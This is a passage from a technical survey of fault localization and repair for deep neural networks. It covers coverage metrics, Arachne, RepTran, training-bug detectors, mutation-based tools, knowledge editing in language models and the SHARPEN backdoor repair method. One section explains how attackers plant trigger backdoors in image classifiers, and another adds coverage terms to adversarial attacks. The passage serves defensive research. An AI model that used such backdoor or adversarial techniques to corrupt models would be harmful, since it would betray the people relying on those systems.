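*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) had already used relevance to find influential neurons rather than faulty ones. Its method, DeepImportance, measures how thoroughly a test set exercises those neurons. The team included all three DeepFault researchers.

The program runs the training images through the network and adds up each neuron's relevance in one chosen layer, normally the last hidden one. The relevance formula includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. The program keeps the *m* neurons with the highest totals and groups each neuron's outputs on the training images into clusters of similar values. An automatic rule chooses the number of clusters, which was two to four per neuron in the experiments. The program then lists every combination of one cluster per neuron and assigns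 each test image to the combination closest to the outputs that image produces in those neurons. Importance-driven coverage is the share of combinations that at least one test image reaches.

Six neurons with two clusters each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Requiring tests to cover these combinations addresses the problem of the clown, whose picture activates the nose neuron and the red neuron together, because reaching each cluster separately is no longer enough. But the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of neurons. With twelve neurons, some networks had up to 69,984 combinations, so 10,000 images could cover at most 14% of them. On LeNet-4, the standard test set's coverage fell from 58.8% with six neurons to 13.5% with ten. Some combinations may also be impossible for any realistic image to reach.

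To check that relevance identifies influential neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues changed the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how much the neurons' outputs changed. On LeNet-5, the outputs of important neurons changed by 4.18 on average, and those of random neurons by 0.93. The check is partly circular, because they used the same kind of relevance calculation to select both the pixels and the neurons. Neurons with large outputs also tend to get more relevance, and their outputs can change by larger amounts.

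A second experiment tested whether the measure responds to meaningful variety. The researchers added noisy copies of the test images, with noise on either the most relevant 2% of pixels or the same number of random pixels. The table shows coverage, measured with six important neurons, for LeNet-4, LeNet-5, the CIFAR-10 network and the self-driving network Dave-2.

| Network | Original test set | With noise on random pixels added | With noise on relevant pixels added |
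|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Noise on relevant pixels always gave higher coverage than noise on random pixels, but only by 1 to 2.5 points. Noise on random pixels raised coverage by 4 to 8.5 points, so most of the increase doesn't depend on whether the changed pixels are relevant.

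Adding adversarial images generally raised coverage more than adding harmless noise. On LeNet-5, coverage with six neurons rose from 47.0% to 48.1% with noise, and to between 49.8% and 51.6% with four kinds of attack. DeepGauge's strong activation coverage rose far more with one of these attacks, from 13.8% to 83.2%. Gerasimou and colleagues take the increase with adversarial images as evidence that their measure is effective at detecting misbehaviour, but they didn't test whether ordinary mistakes are more common in combinations that a test set has missed.

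DeepImportance nevertheless claims less about its neurons than DeepFault or NP-SBFL does. It calls them high-risk because the network relies on them, so they should be tested carefully whether or not their weights are wrong. The loop neuron could rank highly here too, and a tester would then look for more digits with open, closed and nearly closed tops, but the ranking would not imply that the neuron needs repair.

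## Repair as a test of suspiciousness: Arachne and RepTran

If a score finds the parts of a network responsible for an error, changing those parts should correct the error and leave most other answers unchanged. This is a stronger test than exciting suspicious neurons, as DeepFault did, because changing an influential neuron that didn't cause the error would make the network get many answers wrong that it used to get right.

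Researchers measure the outcome with two rates:

repair rate = targeted errors that the change corrects ÷ all targeted errors

break rate = correct answers that the change spoils ÷ all answers that were correct before

The repair rate and the break rate usually have very different denominators. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 cats as dogs and classifies 9,000 other images correctly. A change that corrects 12 of the cats but breaks 45 of the correct classifications has a repair rate of 60% and a break rate of only 0.5%, although it breaks nearly four classifications for each one it corrects.

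### How Arachne chooses weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Arachne, a repair tool that scores individual weights instead of neurons. It considers only the weights that lead into the output layer, and computes two numbers for each from the misclassified images:

- Forward impact is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from. It measures how much the weight currently contributes to a class's score.
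- Gradient loss is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. It measures how much a small adjustment would help.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, and consider four of the weights leading into the output neuron for "dog". If the loss rises by 0.6 for each unit added to the dog score, the gradient loss of each weight is 0.6 times the output of the neuron it comes from.

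| Weight | Value | Output of the neuron before it | Forward impact | Gradient loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

B beats C on both measures, so Arachne drops C. A has a higher gradient loss than B, and D has a higher forward impact, but neither beats B on both. A, B and D therefore form the Pareto front, the set of weights that no other weight beats on both measures. Using the front avoids having to weigh forward impact against gradient loss, but the tester can't control how many weights end up on it. To keep the number small, Arachne first selects only the weights with the highest gradient loss, 20 for each image under repair.

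A search then looks for new values for the chosen weights. The 2019 version used particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate solutions moves towards the best ones found so far. The journal version, *Arachne* (2023), uses differential evolution, which also starts with many candidates, each a list of values for those weights. In every round, the algorithm builds a trial candidate for each existing one by adding a scaled difference between two other candidates to a third. If the third has 0.8 for a weight, the other two have 0.5 and 0.3, and the scale is 0.5, the trial value is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.9. The trial candidate usually retains some of the original candidate's values, and the algorithm keeps the better of the two.

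In the 2019 version, "better" means a higher value of

(errors corrected + 1) ÷ (loss on the errors + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) ÷ (loss on the correct images + 1)

The second half of the formula uses a sample of 200 images that the network classified correctly, so a repair scores worse if it makes the network misclassify them.

### What Arachne corrected

Sohn and colleagues stopped training early to get networks with many errors, then tried to correct one misclassified training image at a time. Arachne corrected the image in 20% of 30 attempts on a network for clothing pictures, 63% on one for traffic signs and 37% on one for CIFAR-10. Choosing weights by gradient loss alone corrected 33% of the traffic signs and 23% of the CIFAR-10 images, while choosing them at random corrected no images.

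The random control is weaker than it looks. Random selection and gradient loss each chose as many weights as there were images to correct, which in this experiment was one. A single random weight in the traffic-sign network usually leads to one of the 41 classes other than the correct class and the one the network predicted, and changing it can't correct the mistake. The comparison between random selection and gradient loss is fair because each chose one weight, and it shows that the gradient is useful. But Arachne chooses weights from a Pareto front, which can contain several, so part of its lead over gradient loss may come from having more weights to adjust.

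The selection of weights was fairly consistent across runs. For the most frequent CIFAR-10 error, cats misclassified as dogs, 30 runs with different samples of five images selected about 5.4 weights each on average. Together they selected 86 different weights, about half of the 163 there would have been if no two runs had shared a weight.

These repairs reduced the error by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, but the network then misclassified more dogs. Making the network more likely to answer "cat" would have both effects without improving its ability to tell the animals apart. That would trade one kind of mistake for another, which Sohn and colleagues accept when one class matters more to the user. They also doubt whether a misbehaving network contains a fault, since nobody introduced one, and use the word "fault" only for convenience.

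Retraining the network on the same few images corrected more of them than Arachne did, but it also did more damage to correct answers. For birds misclassified as deer, retraining corrected 75% of the targeted images, compared with Arachne's 44%. But only 20% of the retraining attempts corrected at least one image without breaking any of the 200 sampled correct answers, compared with 80% of Arachne's attempts.

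Most of these figures come from the images that the search used. *Arachne* provides better evidence that a repair can generalize. It reports that its patches corrected 61.3% of unseen misbehaviour on average, compared with 10.2% for a rival technique.

### RepTran's neuron score

Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, extended Arachne to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which exchanges information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. The feed-forward network computes

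output = *W*₂ × σ(*W*₁ × input + *b*₁) + *b*₂

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are biases and σ is an activation function. In the model they repaired, *W*₁ expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and *W*₂ reduces them to 768 again. RepTran changes weights only in the last of the 12 blocks, whose feed-forward network has about 4.7 million of them.

It first scores the 3,072 neurons in the middle. Each neuron's score is the product of two quantities, both rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

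For each neuron, RepTran computes one quantity that compares how the neuron varies on errors and on correct answers. Covariance measures how far two neurons' outputs rise and fall together, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. RepTran adds up the absolute values of the neuron's variance and its covariances with all the other neurons. It does this once for the correctly classified images and once for the errors, then takes the difference. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and one of them has a variance of 0.5 and covariances of 0.2 and −0.1 on correct images, and a variance of 1.5 and covariances of −0.6 and 0.3 on errors. The totals are 0.8 and 2.4, so the difference is 1.6.

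The other quantity is the neuron's mean activation on the errors. It resembles a graded version of DeepFault's count of the failures on which a neuron is active, but it doesn't include the neuron's activation on successes.

The covariance term has two weaknesses. First, the errors all involve one class or one pair of classes, while the correct images come from every class, so a neuron may behave differently between the two groups because the images show different things. DeepFault avoids this problem by analysing each class separately. Second, with only 14 to 56 errors of each kind and thousands of neurons, chance alone produces many covariances well above or below zero, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling out.

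Ishimoto and colleagues tested each quantity by removing it. Without mean activation, the repair rate fell significantly on one of their two image collections. Removing the covariance term made no significant difference to either rate on either collection, so mean activation on errors seems to account for most of the effect on repair.

RepTran scores a weight by computing Arachne's forward impact and gradient loss and multiplying each by the score of the middle neuron that the weight connects to. It rescales both products to between 0 and 1 and averages them. This gives a single ranking, unlike a Pareto front, so the tester can choose how many weights to change. Replacing the equal average with a 10:90 or 90:10 split made no significant difference.

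Differential evolution then looks for new values. It starts from random values with the same mean and spread as the weight table, and maximizes

average score on correct images + α × average score on errors

An image scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and 1 ÷ (1 + loss) if it doesn't. Ishimoto and colleagues set α, the weight on the errors, to 10. Correcting one of 20 errors can then raise the total by up to 0.5, as much as the total could fall if the network misclassified half of the images it used to get right. They found no significant difference with α as low as 1, but even then correcting one error in 20 counts as much as keeping 5% of the correct answers.

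### The repair experiment

The experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The transformer was 91.2% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 86.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. For each dataset, Ishimoto and colleagues picked nine groups of errors. Three were the most frequent confusions between two classes, three were images wrongly assigned to one class, and three were images of one class wrongly assigned to other classes. They used one set of images to choose the weights and search for new values, and another to measure both rates.

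The table gives averages over the 18 groups, with five runs for each. The last two columns show the published rates as approximate numbers of test images per group.

| Method | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% | 15 | 134 |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% | 3 | 13 |
| Random weights | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 1.6 | 15 |
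| Random weights | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% | under 0.1 | under 5 |

RepTran had the highest repair rate in all 18 groups, though its rates ranged from 14.4% to 95.2%. Some groups had only eight or nine test images, so their rates are imprecise. The comparison with 472 random weights is much better evidence than Arachne's original control, because it uses the same search, the same number of weights and unseen images. It shows that changing the weights selected by the scores is far more effective at correcting the targeted errors than changing random ones.

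Changing those weights can also do far more damage. RepTran broke about nine correct answers for each error it corrected, compared with about ten for the random weights and four for Arachne. In the worst group, it corrected about 12 of 13 errors and broke about 490 correct answers. These ratios are rough, because the published break rates have only one decimal place. They also leave out any other errors that a repair happened to correct, so they don't give the change in overall accuracy. A method that corrects more errors may also have to tackle harder ones. Still, RepTran did only slightly less damage per correction than random selection, and one would expect a larger difference if it had found weights specific to the error.

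### Equal numbers of weights

Most of the gap between RepTran and Arachne comes from the number of weights each selects. To compare them fairly, Ishimoto and colleagues built a version of Arachne that ranks weights by the average of forward impact and gradient loss, then selects as many of the top weights as the tester wants. They combined the repair rate and the share of correct answers preserved into a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

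| Weights changed | CIFAR-100: RepTran | Adjusted Arachne | Random | Tiny-ImageNet: RepTran | Adjusted Arachne | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

The neuron score helps when the search can change only 11 weights, but the advantage almost disappears at 472 weights and reverses slightly at 944. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of the eight comparisons.

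Yet the two methods mostly chose different weights. At the median overlap, two lists of 472 weights would share about 109. Very different sets of weights can therefore repair the same errors about equally well, which makes it hard to argue that the errors are located in either set.

The comparison with PRoViT, an existing repair tool for vision transformers, supports the same conclusion. PRoViT's simplest version fine-tunes the network, training it further on the misclassified images until the network classifies them all correctly. In this experiment, this version could change the whole feed-forward network in the last block. Compared with RepTran, its repair rate on unseen images was 10% higher on average and its break rate 20% higher, and it took 84% less time. A second version trains briefly and then uses linear programming, which finds the best values that satisfy a set of constraints.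 Its repair rate was 5% higher than RepTran's and its break rate 20% lower, but it took 51% longer. A version that used only linear programming ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet groups.

Ishimoto and colleagues correctly conclude that no version beats RepTran on repair, damage and speed together, but two versions repaired at least as much as RepTran without selecting suspicious weights within the layer. So selecting weights isn't necessary for a successful repair, though it makes a limited search practical.

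### A good place to edit need not be the cause

Changing a weight can be an effective way to correct an error that arose elsewhere in the network. If bad weights in an early layer distort the features of a picture, adjusting a later layer can often compensate. Arachne and RepTran search only near the end of the network, so they would select late weights to change even if the problem began in the first layer.

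The cause may also lie outside the network, in its training data. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) applies Arachne's two measures to unfair decisions, to find weights that contribute to treating groups such as men and women differently. One of its fairness measures divides the rate of favourable decisions for one group by the rate for the other. If a model approves 18% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines. Openja and colleagues report that their method improves fairness more than Arachne does, while preserving accuracy, on four sets of face images and four tables of personal data. They also point out that networks often learn such biases from their training data. Changing the weights may make the decisions fairer, but it doesn't correct the data.

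In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already tested this objection on language models by asking whether the best layer to edit is the one where a fact appears to be stored. They located facts with causal tracing, which gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", adds noise to the name so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001 with noise and rises to 0.462 when those layers are restored, the restoration has recovered half of the lost probability.

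Hase and colleagues edited individual layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to make it give a chosen false answer for each of 652 facts it knew. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At the editing method's usual layer, edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact, with a correlation of −0.13.

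The edits succeeded almost completely in nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained much less. Across five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They think tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact without showing where to change it.

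Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by comparing the best possible edits at chosen and random places. They studied 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), chosen because their activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while editing random heads mostly didn't. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. For five of 24 random heads, editing that head alone matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model.

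This was one model and one kind of behaviour, but it suggests another explanation for why RepTran's chosen weights did better than random ones. Differential evolution with at most 50 rounds is a weak search, and a stronger one might find much better repairs in the random weights. The scores may identify places where repair is easy to find, rather than the only places where it is possible.

Location can still matter for whether a correction lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, restricting the training on each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. SimNPO, the most effective of the existing forgetting methods they tried, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given the locations of the right weights, but its changes barely favoured those weights. Its ROC-AUC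 for telling them from other weights was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.915 for the method given the locations.

After brief further training on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten addresses resurfaced with the informed method than with SimNPO. For phone and driver's license numbers, the two methods were equally resistant. Because they use different training objectives, the location of the edits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues shows that a model can stop giving an answer even when the edit largely missed the weights that stored it. A high repair rate on unseen images therefore doesn't establish where an error came from. Briefly retraining the repaired network on other images would be a useful extra check.

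### Repair with DeepFault's own scores

Eniser and colleagues consider neurons with high DeepFault scores undertrained, but no published study seems to have tested this by using the scores to choose what to repair and comparing the result with a random choice. Lyu and colleagues used related counts to repair faulty controllers, but did not compare the result with a random choice.

*NNrepair* (2021), a similar method, looks for patterns of active and inactive neurons that normally accompany correct answers, and treats neurons that depart from these patterns on failing inputs as suspicious. It then picks the incoming weights that affect those neurons more on failing inputs than on passing ones, and solves a set of constraints to find new values for them. Because it chooses neurons differently from DeepFault, its results can't confirm DeepFault's scores.

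A fair test of those scores would run the same search on weights from DeepFault's top neurons and, separately, on an equal number of weights from random neurons in the same layers. It should also include neurons chosen only for their high mean activation on the errors, since RepTran's results suggest that this simpler measure may be enough.

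## Networks whose fault is known: training bugs and planted backdoors

Researchers can check a localization directly when they already know what is wrong with a network. They can use a network whose building or training code had a bug that programmers later fixed, since the corrected code shows what the mistake was. They can also plant a backdoor, which makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input.

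### Watching the values during training

A program that trains a network consists largely of choices, such as the number of layers, the activation and loss functions, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A bad choice often leaves the network learning poorly or not at all, without crashing the program.

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) looks for such mistakes with a callback, a function that the Keras library runs after every batch of training examples. For each layer, the callback averages the outputs before and after the activation function, the weights, and the latest changes to the weights. It stops training if any average is infinite or not a number, is zero in at least a quarter of the iterations, or stays the same for 50 iterations. It also stops if the loss and accuracy are no longer improving. The error message names the layer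 and the stage of the calculation where the check failed.

The callback detected a problem in 34 of 40 buggy programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Three checks built into Keras together detected 32, nearly as many. The callback's main advantage was identifying the right layer or setting in 21 programs, while the Keras checks identified none. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, and a tool that flagged every program would have detected all 40.

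The callback can report the wrong layer because abnormal values spread through the network. In one program, the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the translated version of the tool reported an error in layer 2. Abnormal values appeared there, but the mistake was in the learning rate, which affects every layer.

Some bugs produce no abnormal numbers. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sorts pictures of car crashes into three levels of severity. The program has the wrong loss function, the wrong final activation function and the wrong number of output neurons, but DeepLocalize found no fault in it. The paper's tool, DEFault, was trained on about 14,650 correct and faulty programs. It detected about 94% of the faults in 52 real faulty programs but correctly diagnosed only about 63%.

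### Changing the model and counting the effects

*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents deepmufl, a tool that adapts the mutation-based techniques Metallaxis and MUSE to trained networks. The tool can make 79 kinds of change to a model, such as halving a neuron's weights, deleting a layer or replacing an activation function. It runs the test inputs through each changed model without retraining it.

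One of its formulas scores a change as *f* ÷ (*f* + *p*), where *f* is the number of wrong answers the change affects and *p* is the number of right ones. A layer's score is the highest score among its changes. Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network that gets four of six test inputs wrong. The table shows four of the twelve changes.

| Layer | Change to the model | Wrong answers affected (of 4) | Right answers affected (of 2) | Score |
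|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halve one neuron's weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Replace ReLU with softmax | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Halve one neuron's weights | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Replace ReLU with softmax | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Layer 2 ranks first, and its highest-scoring change suggests the fix. The developer still has to correct the code and retrain, because the existing weights were trained with the wrong activation function.

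deepmufl ranked a buggy layer first for 53 of 109 bugs from Stack Overflow using its best formula, MUSE, which counts only changes between right and wrong answers. Four other tools each identified between 21 and 30 of the bugs, with DeepLocalize at 26. Only deepmufl found the bug in a network that had to predict negative numbers but had a ReLU at the output, which can't produce them. DeepLocalize missed it because it looks for numerical errors during training, and there were none.

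MUSE was the worst of the seven techniques that Pearson and colleagues tried on real program bugs. It probably does better here because 80 of the 109 bugs are wrong activation functions, and one of the changes deepmufl tries is replacing an activation function. A single change to ordinary code is rarely so close to a real fix.

The result would be easier to interpret with a random baseline. Picking a layer at random in a two-layer network succeeds half the time, and deepmufl always ranks some layer first, while the other tools may report nothing. Deepmufl works only on the saved model, so it can't find mistakes in the learning rate or the training data. Ghanbari and colleagues considered including DeepFault in the comparison, but its code worked only on the examples supplied with it.

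### Several correct fixes for one bug

A badly trained network often has more than one good fix. If it learns too slowly, a programmer might raise the learning rate or train for longer. A tool that suggests one of these looks wrong if the answer key lists only the other.

Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four tools on 22 faulty models. They planted a single fault in each of 13 models and took the other nine from Stack Overflow. Only these nine, from a published set of 58 real faults, could be reproduced reliably in an earlier study.

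To find other valid fixes, they started from each faulty model and changed one setting at a time, training every variant ten times. They kept up to five of the best variants that were at least as accurate as the model they came from, then changed those further, for up to 48 hours per fault. Any variant that matched the known fix's average performance counted as a valid fix. The search found an average of 69 per planted fault and 28 per real one, but none for four faults.

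The table shows each tool's recall (the share of true faults it named) and precision (the share of its suggestions that were true faults), measured first against the known fix alone and then against the valid fix closest to the tool's answer. The GPT-4 results come from an extended version of the study, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | How it works | Recall, known fix | Recall, closest fix | Precision, known fix | Precision, closest fix |
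|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Classifiers trained on faulty programs | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Neuralint | 23 rules applied to the code | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | Rules for code and training values | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Extended version of DeepLocalize | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | Language model that reads the code | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

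The 2024 abstract gives DeepFD's final precision as 0.41, but the individual results average 0.37.

Accepting several fixes is fairer, but it also raises the scores of tools that guess. DeepFD can't identify a bad choice of starting weights, which is one of the planted faults. Its recall on that fault still rose from 0 to 0.67, because the search had found 240 valid fixes and one of them resembled DeepFD's answer.

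The study provides no evidence that DeepFD does better than guessing. DeepFD can name only five kinds of fault, and it listed about three of them for each planted fault. Random lists of the same lengths, drawn from those five kinds, would have an average recall of about 0.37 against the known fixes, compared with DeepFD's 0.31. With only 22 faults, this difference means little.

GPT-4's results are much harder to explain by guessing. It named every planted fault while suggesting, on average, only about four of the 16 listed kinds of fault. Its recall on the real faults was lower, at 0.62. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones would probably do better. Some of its success may come from the Stack Overflow posts being in its training data, but that wouldn't explain why it did better on the planted faults.

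Kim and colleagues also asked three GPT models to repair 30 faulty models by choosing new settings, which significantly improved 28 of them. Telling the GPT models which settings were faulty had made little difference in a preliminary test. On seven news classifiers with different planted faults, GPT-4's repairs each averaged 81% accuracy, close to the original 82%. GPT-4 seems to have chosen settings that suit the task without needing to diagnose each fault. Only 18% of the GPT models' successful repairs of planted faults changed the kind of setting that the researchers had altered. Successful repairs in the experiments with Arachne and RepTran did not require finding the original cause either.

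### Backdoors as a partial answer key

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and labeling all of those images as one target class. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but assigns most images with the trigger to the target class.

A planted backdoor gives researchers more information than an ordinary error does. They know what caused the failures, can produce as many as they want, and can compare the network with a copy saved before the attack. But they don't know which neurons carry the response to the trigger, because training determined that.

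*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the saved copy to score neurons. Its method, SHARPEN, is based on the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among the contributors. Suppose a class score is 0 without neurons A and B, 2 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both. A adds 2 if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6, and the two values add up to the joint score of 10. Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them with Deep SHAP, which compares each neuron's output with its output on ordinary images.

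SHARPEN calculates every neuron's contribution on an image with the trigger, once in the attacked network and once in the clean copy. The absolute difference between the two contributions is the neuron's score, and a layer's score is the average over its neurons. If three neurons contribute 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in the clean copy and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 in the attacked network, they score 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the layer scores 0.3. SHARPEN selects the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring neurons within them.

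Some of these differences may come from the extra training rather than the backdoor. Sun and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data, then for ten more with triggered images added. Ten more passes on clean images would also have changed the weights, and a third copy trained that way would show by how much.

SHARPEN repairs the network by searching for new weights for the selected neurons. It tries random changes and shifts later attempts towards the most successful ones, taking into account which weights work best when changed together. The search aims for a low attack success rate, high accuracy on ordinary images and small weight changes.

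The team tested three kinds of trigger on three image networks, using 1,000 test images for the repair and the rest to measure attack success. In VGG13, a CIFAR-10 classifier, attack success fell from 94–99% to 1–2%, and accuracy dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points. In ResNet18, a traffic-sign classifier, the triggers almost stopped working and accuracy rose. The results were weaker in VGG16, a larger photograph classifier. Removing the backdoor triggered by a small square in the corner reduced accuracy from 91% to about 80%, and a watermark trigger still worked on about 13% of images after the repair.

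SHARPEN had a better average score than its six rivals on each network, but at least one of the rivals' figures must be wrong, because it implies an accuracy above 100%.

The controls are more informative about localization. Sun and colleagues ran the same repair on the highest-scoring neurons, an equal number of random neurons, and the lowest-scoring neurons. The table shows how much each repair reduced the problem.

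| Problem | Highest-scoring neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial images in VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race in an income predictor | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

The scores clearly identify neurons where this search can remove the backdoor. Part of their success may come from choosing the right layers, since the paper doesn't state whether the random neurons came from the same layers. The contrast between selected and random neurons is almost as large for adversarial images, where nobody planted a fault, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons contain the fault.

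The fairness result is different because changing random neurons removed more than a third of the problem. This could be because biased training data affected neurons throughout the network. The income predictor is also much smaller, so the random neurons may have made up a larger share of it.

SHARPEN's scoring of backdoors has limited practical use, because anyone who has the clean copy could use that instead. It is valuable as an experiment, though, and researchers could make it stricter. They could let only a chosen set of neurons change during training on the triggered images, much as Boglioni and colleagues did with weights and personal details, and then check whether a score identifies that set. Researchers could test DeepFault's scores the same way.

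### Failures without a faulty neuron

A training bug is a mistake in a line of code that a programmer can correct, but its effects may spread throughout the trained network. A wrong learning rate, for example, affects every weight that training adjusts, so no list of suspicious neurons can identify the bug. With a backdoor, the code may be correct, and the fault is in the training data.

An ordinary misclassification may occur without a training bug or a planted backdoor. It may come from missing data, an ambiguous label or a network that is too small for the task. Wardat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer during training doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug, since no network can guarantee perfect classification.

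Missing data can leave a network with weights that suit its training examples but not later inputs. For example, a driving network trained only on daytime pictures may fail at night. Changing a few neurons might help, but the tester would need night pictures to find the right changes, and the changed neurons need not have been defective.

Some failures are unavoidable when labels are ambiguous. Suppose a test set contains 100 identical images of a badly written digit, 60 labelled as 4s and 40 as 9s. The network gives the same answer to all of them, so it must get at least 40 wrong, whatever its weights are.

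A network can also be too small to get every answer right. Suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output before any activation function must be positive only when exactly one input is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the bias *b*. The neuron must satisfy

*b* ≤ 0, *w*₁ + *b* > 0, *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*, which is at least 0, and this contradicts the last condition. Repairing the network's one neuron can change which of the four inputs fails, but it can't make all four succeed, so the network needs more neurons.

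Suspiciousness scoring still ranks the neurons in such cases. If the network classifies all 100 ambiguous digits as 4s and a tester scores the 9s separately, the 40 failures all activate the same neurons. Those that are usually inactive on clearly written 9s get high scores, even though no change to their weights could make all 100 answers right.

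## Raising neuron coverage on purpose: the Harel-Canada experiment

Testers who use neuron coverage assume that a test set is better if it activates more neurons. Much of the early evidence came from adding adversarial images to a test set and seeing whether coverage rose. But an attack finds failures because it searches for them, and higher coverage may be a side effect. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search probably found the faults that earlier studies had credited to high coverage.

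Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage and checked how this affected the tests. This is more informative than observing a correlation, because the researchers can hold other differences between test sets fixed, such as size.

### Adding a coverage term to an attack

They started with two standard attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for a small change that makes the network wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit per pixel. To each they added a term that rewards even activity within a layer. For CW, the program minimizes

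α × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × (sum over layers of the unevenness of the neurons' outputs)

The attack loss is low when the network's answer is wrong, and λ sets how much the new term counts. The measure of unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. This is the sum of *q* × ln(*n* × *q*) over the neurons in a layer, where *q* is a neuron's share of the layer's total output and *n* is the number of neurons.

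Suppose four neurons have outputs 10, 1, 1 and 0. Their unevenness is 0.82. After layer scaling, only the first passes a threshold of 0.2, so coverage is 25%. If the attack changes the outputs to 10, 6, 5 and 3, unevenness falls to 0.09 and coverage rises to 75%.

More even activity doesn't always raise coverage. If three neurons go from 8, 1 and 1 to 4, 3 and 3, their activity is much more even, but the scaled outputs are still 1, 0 and 0, so coverage stays at a third. In an earlier master's thesis with the same title, Harel-Canada (2019) explains that the attack doesn't use coverage directly because calculating it took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack needs thousands of steps.

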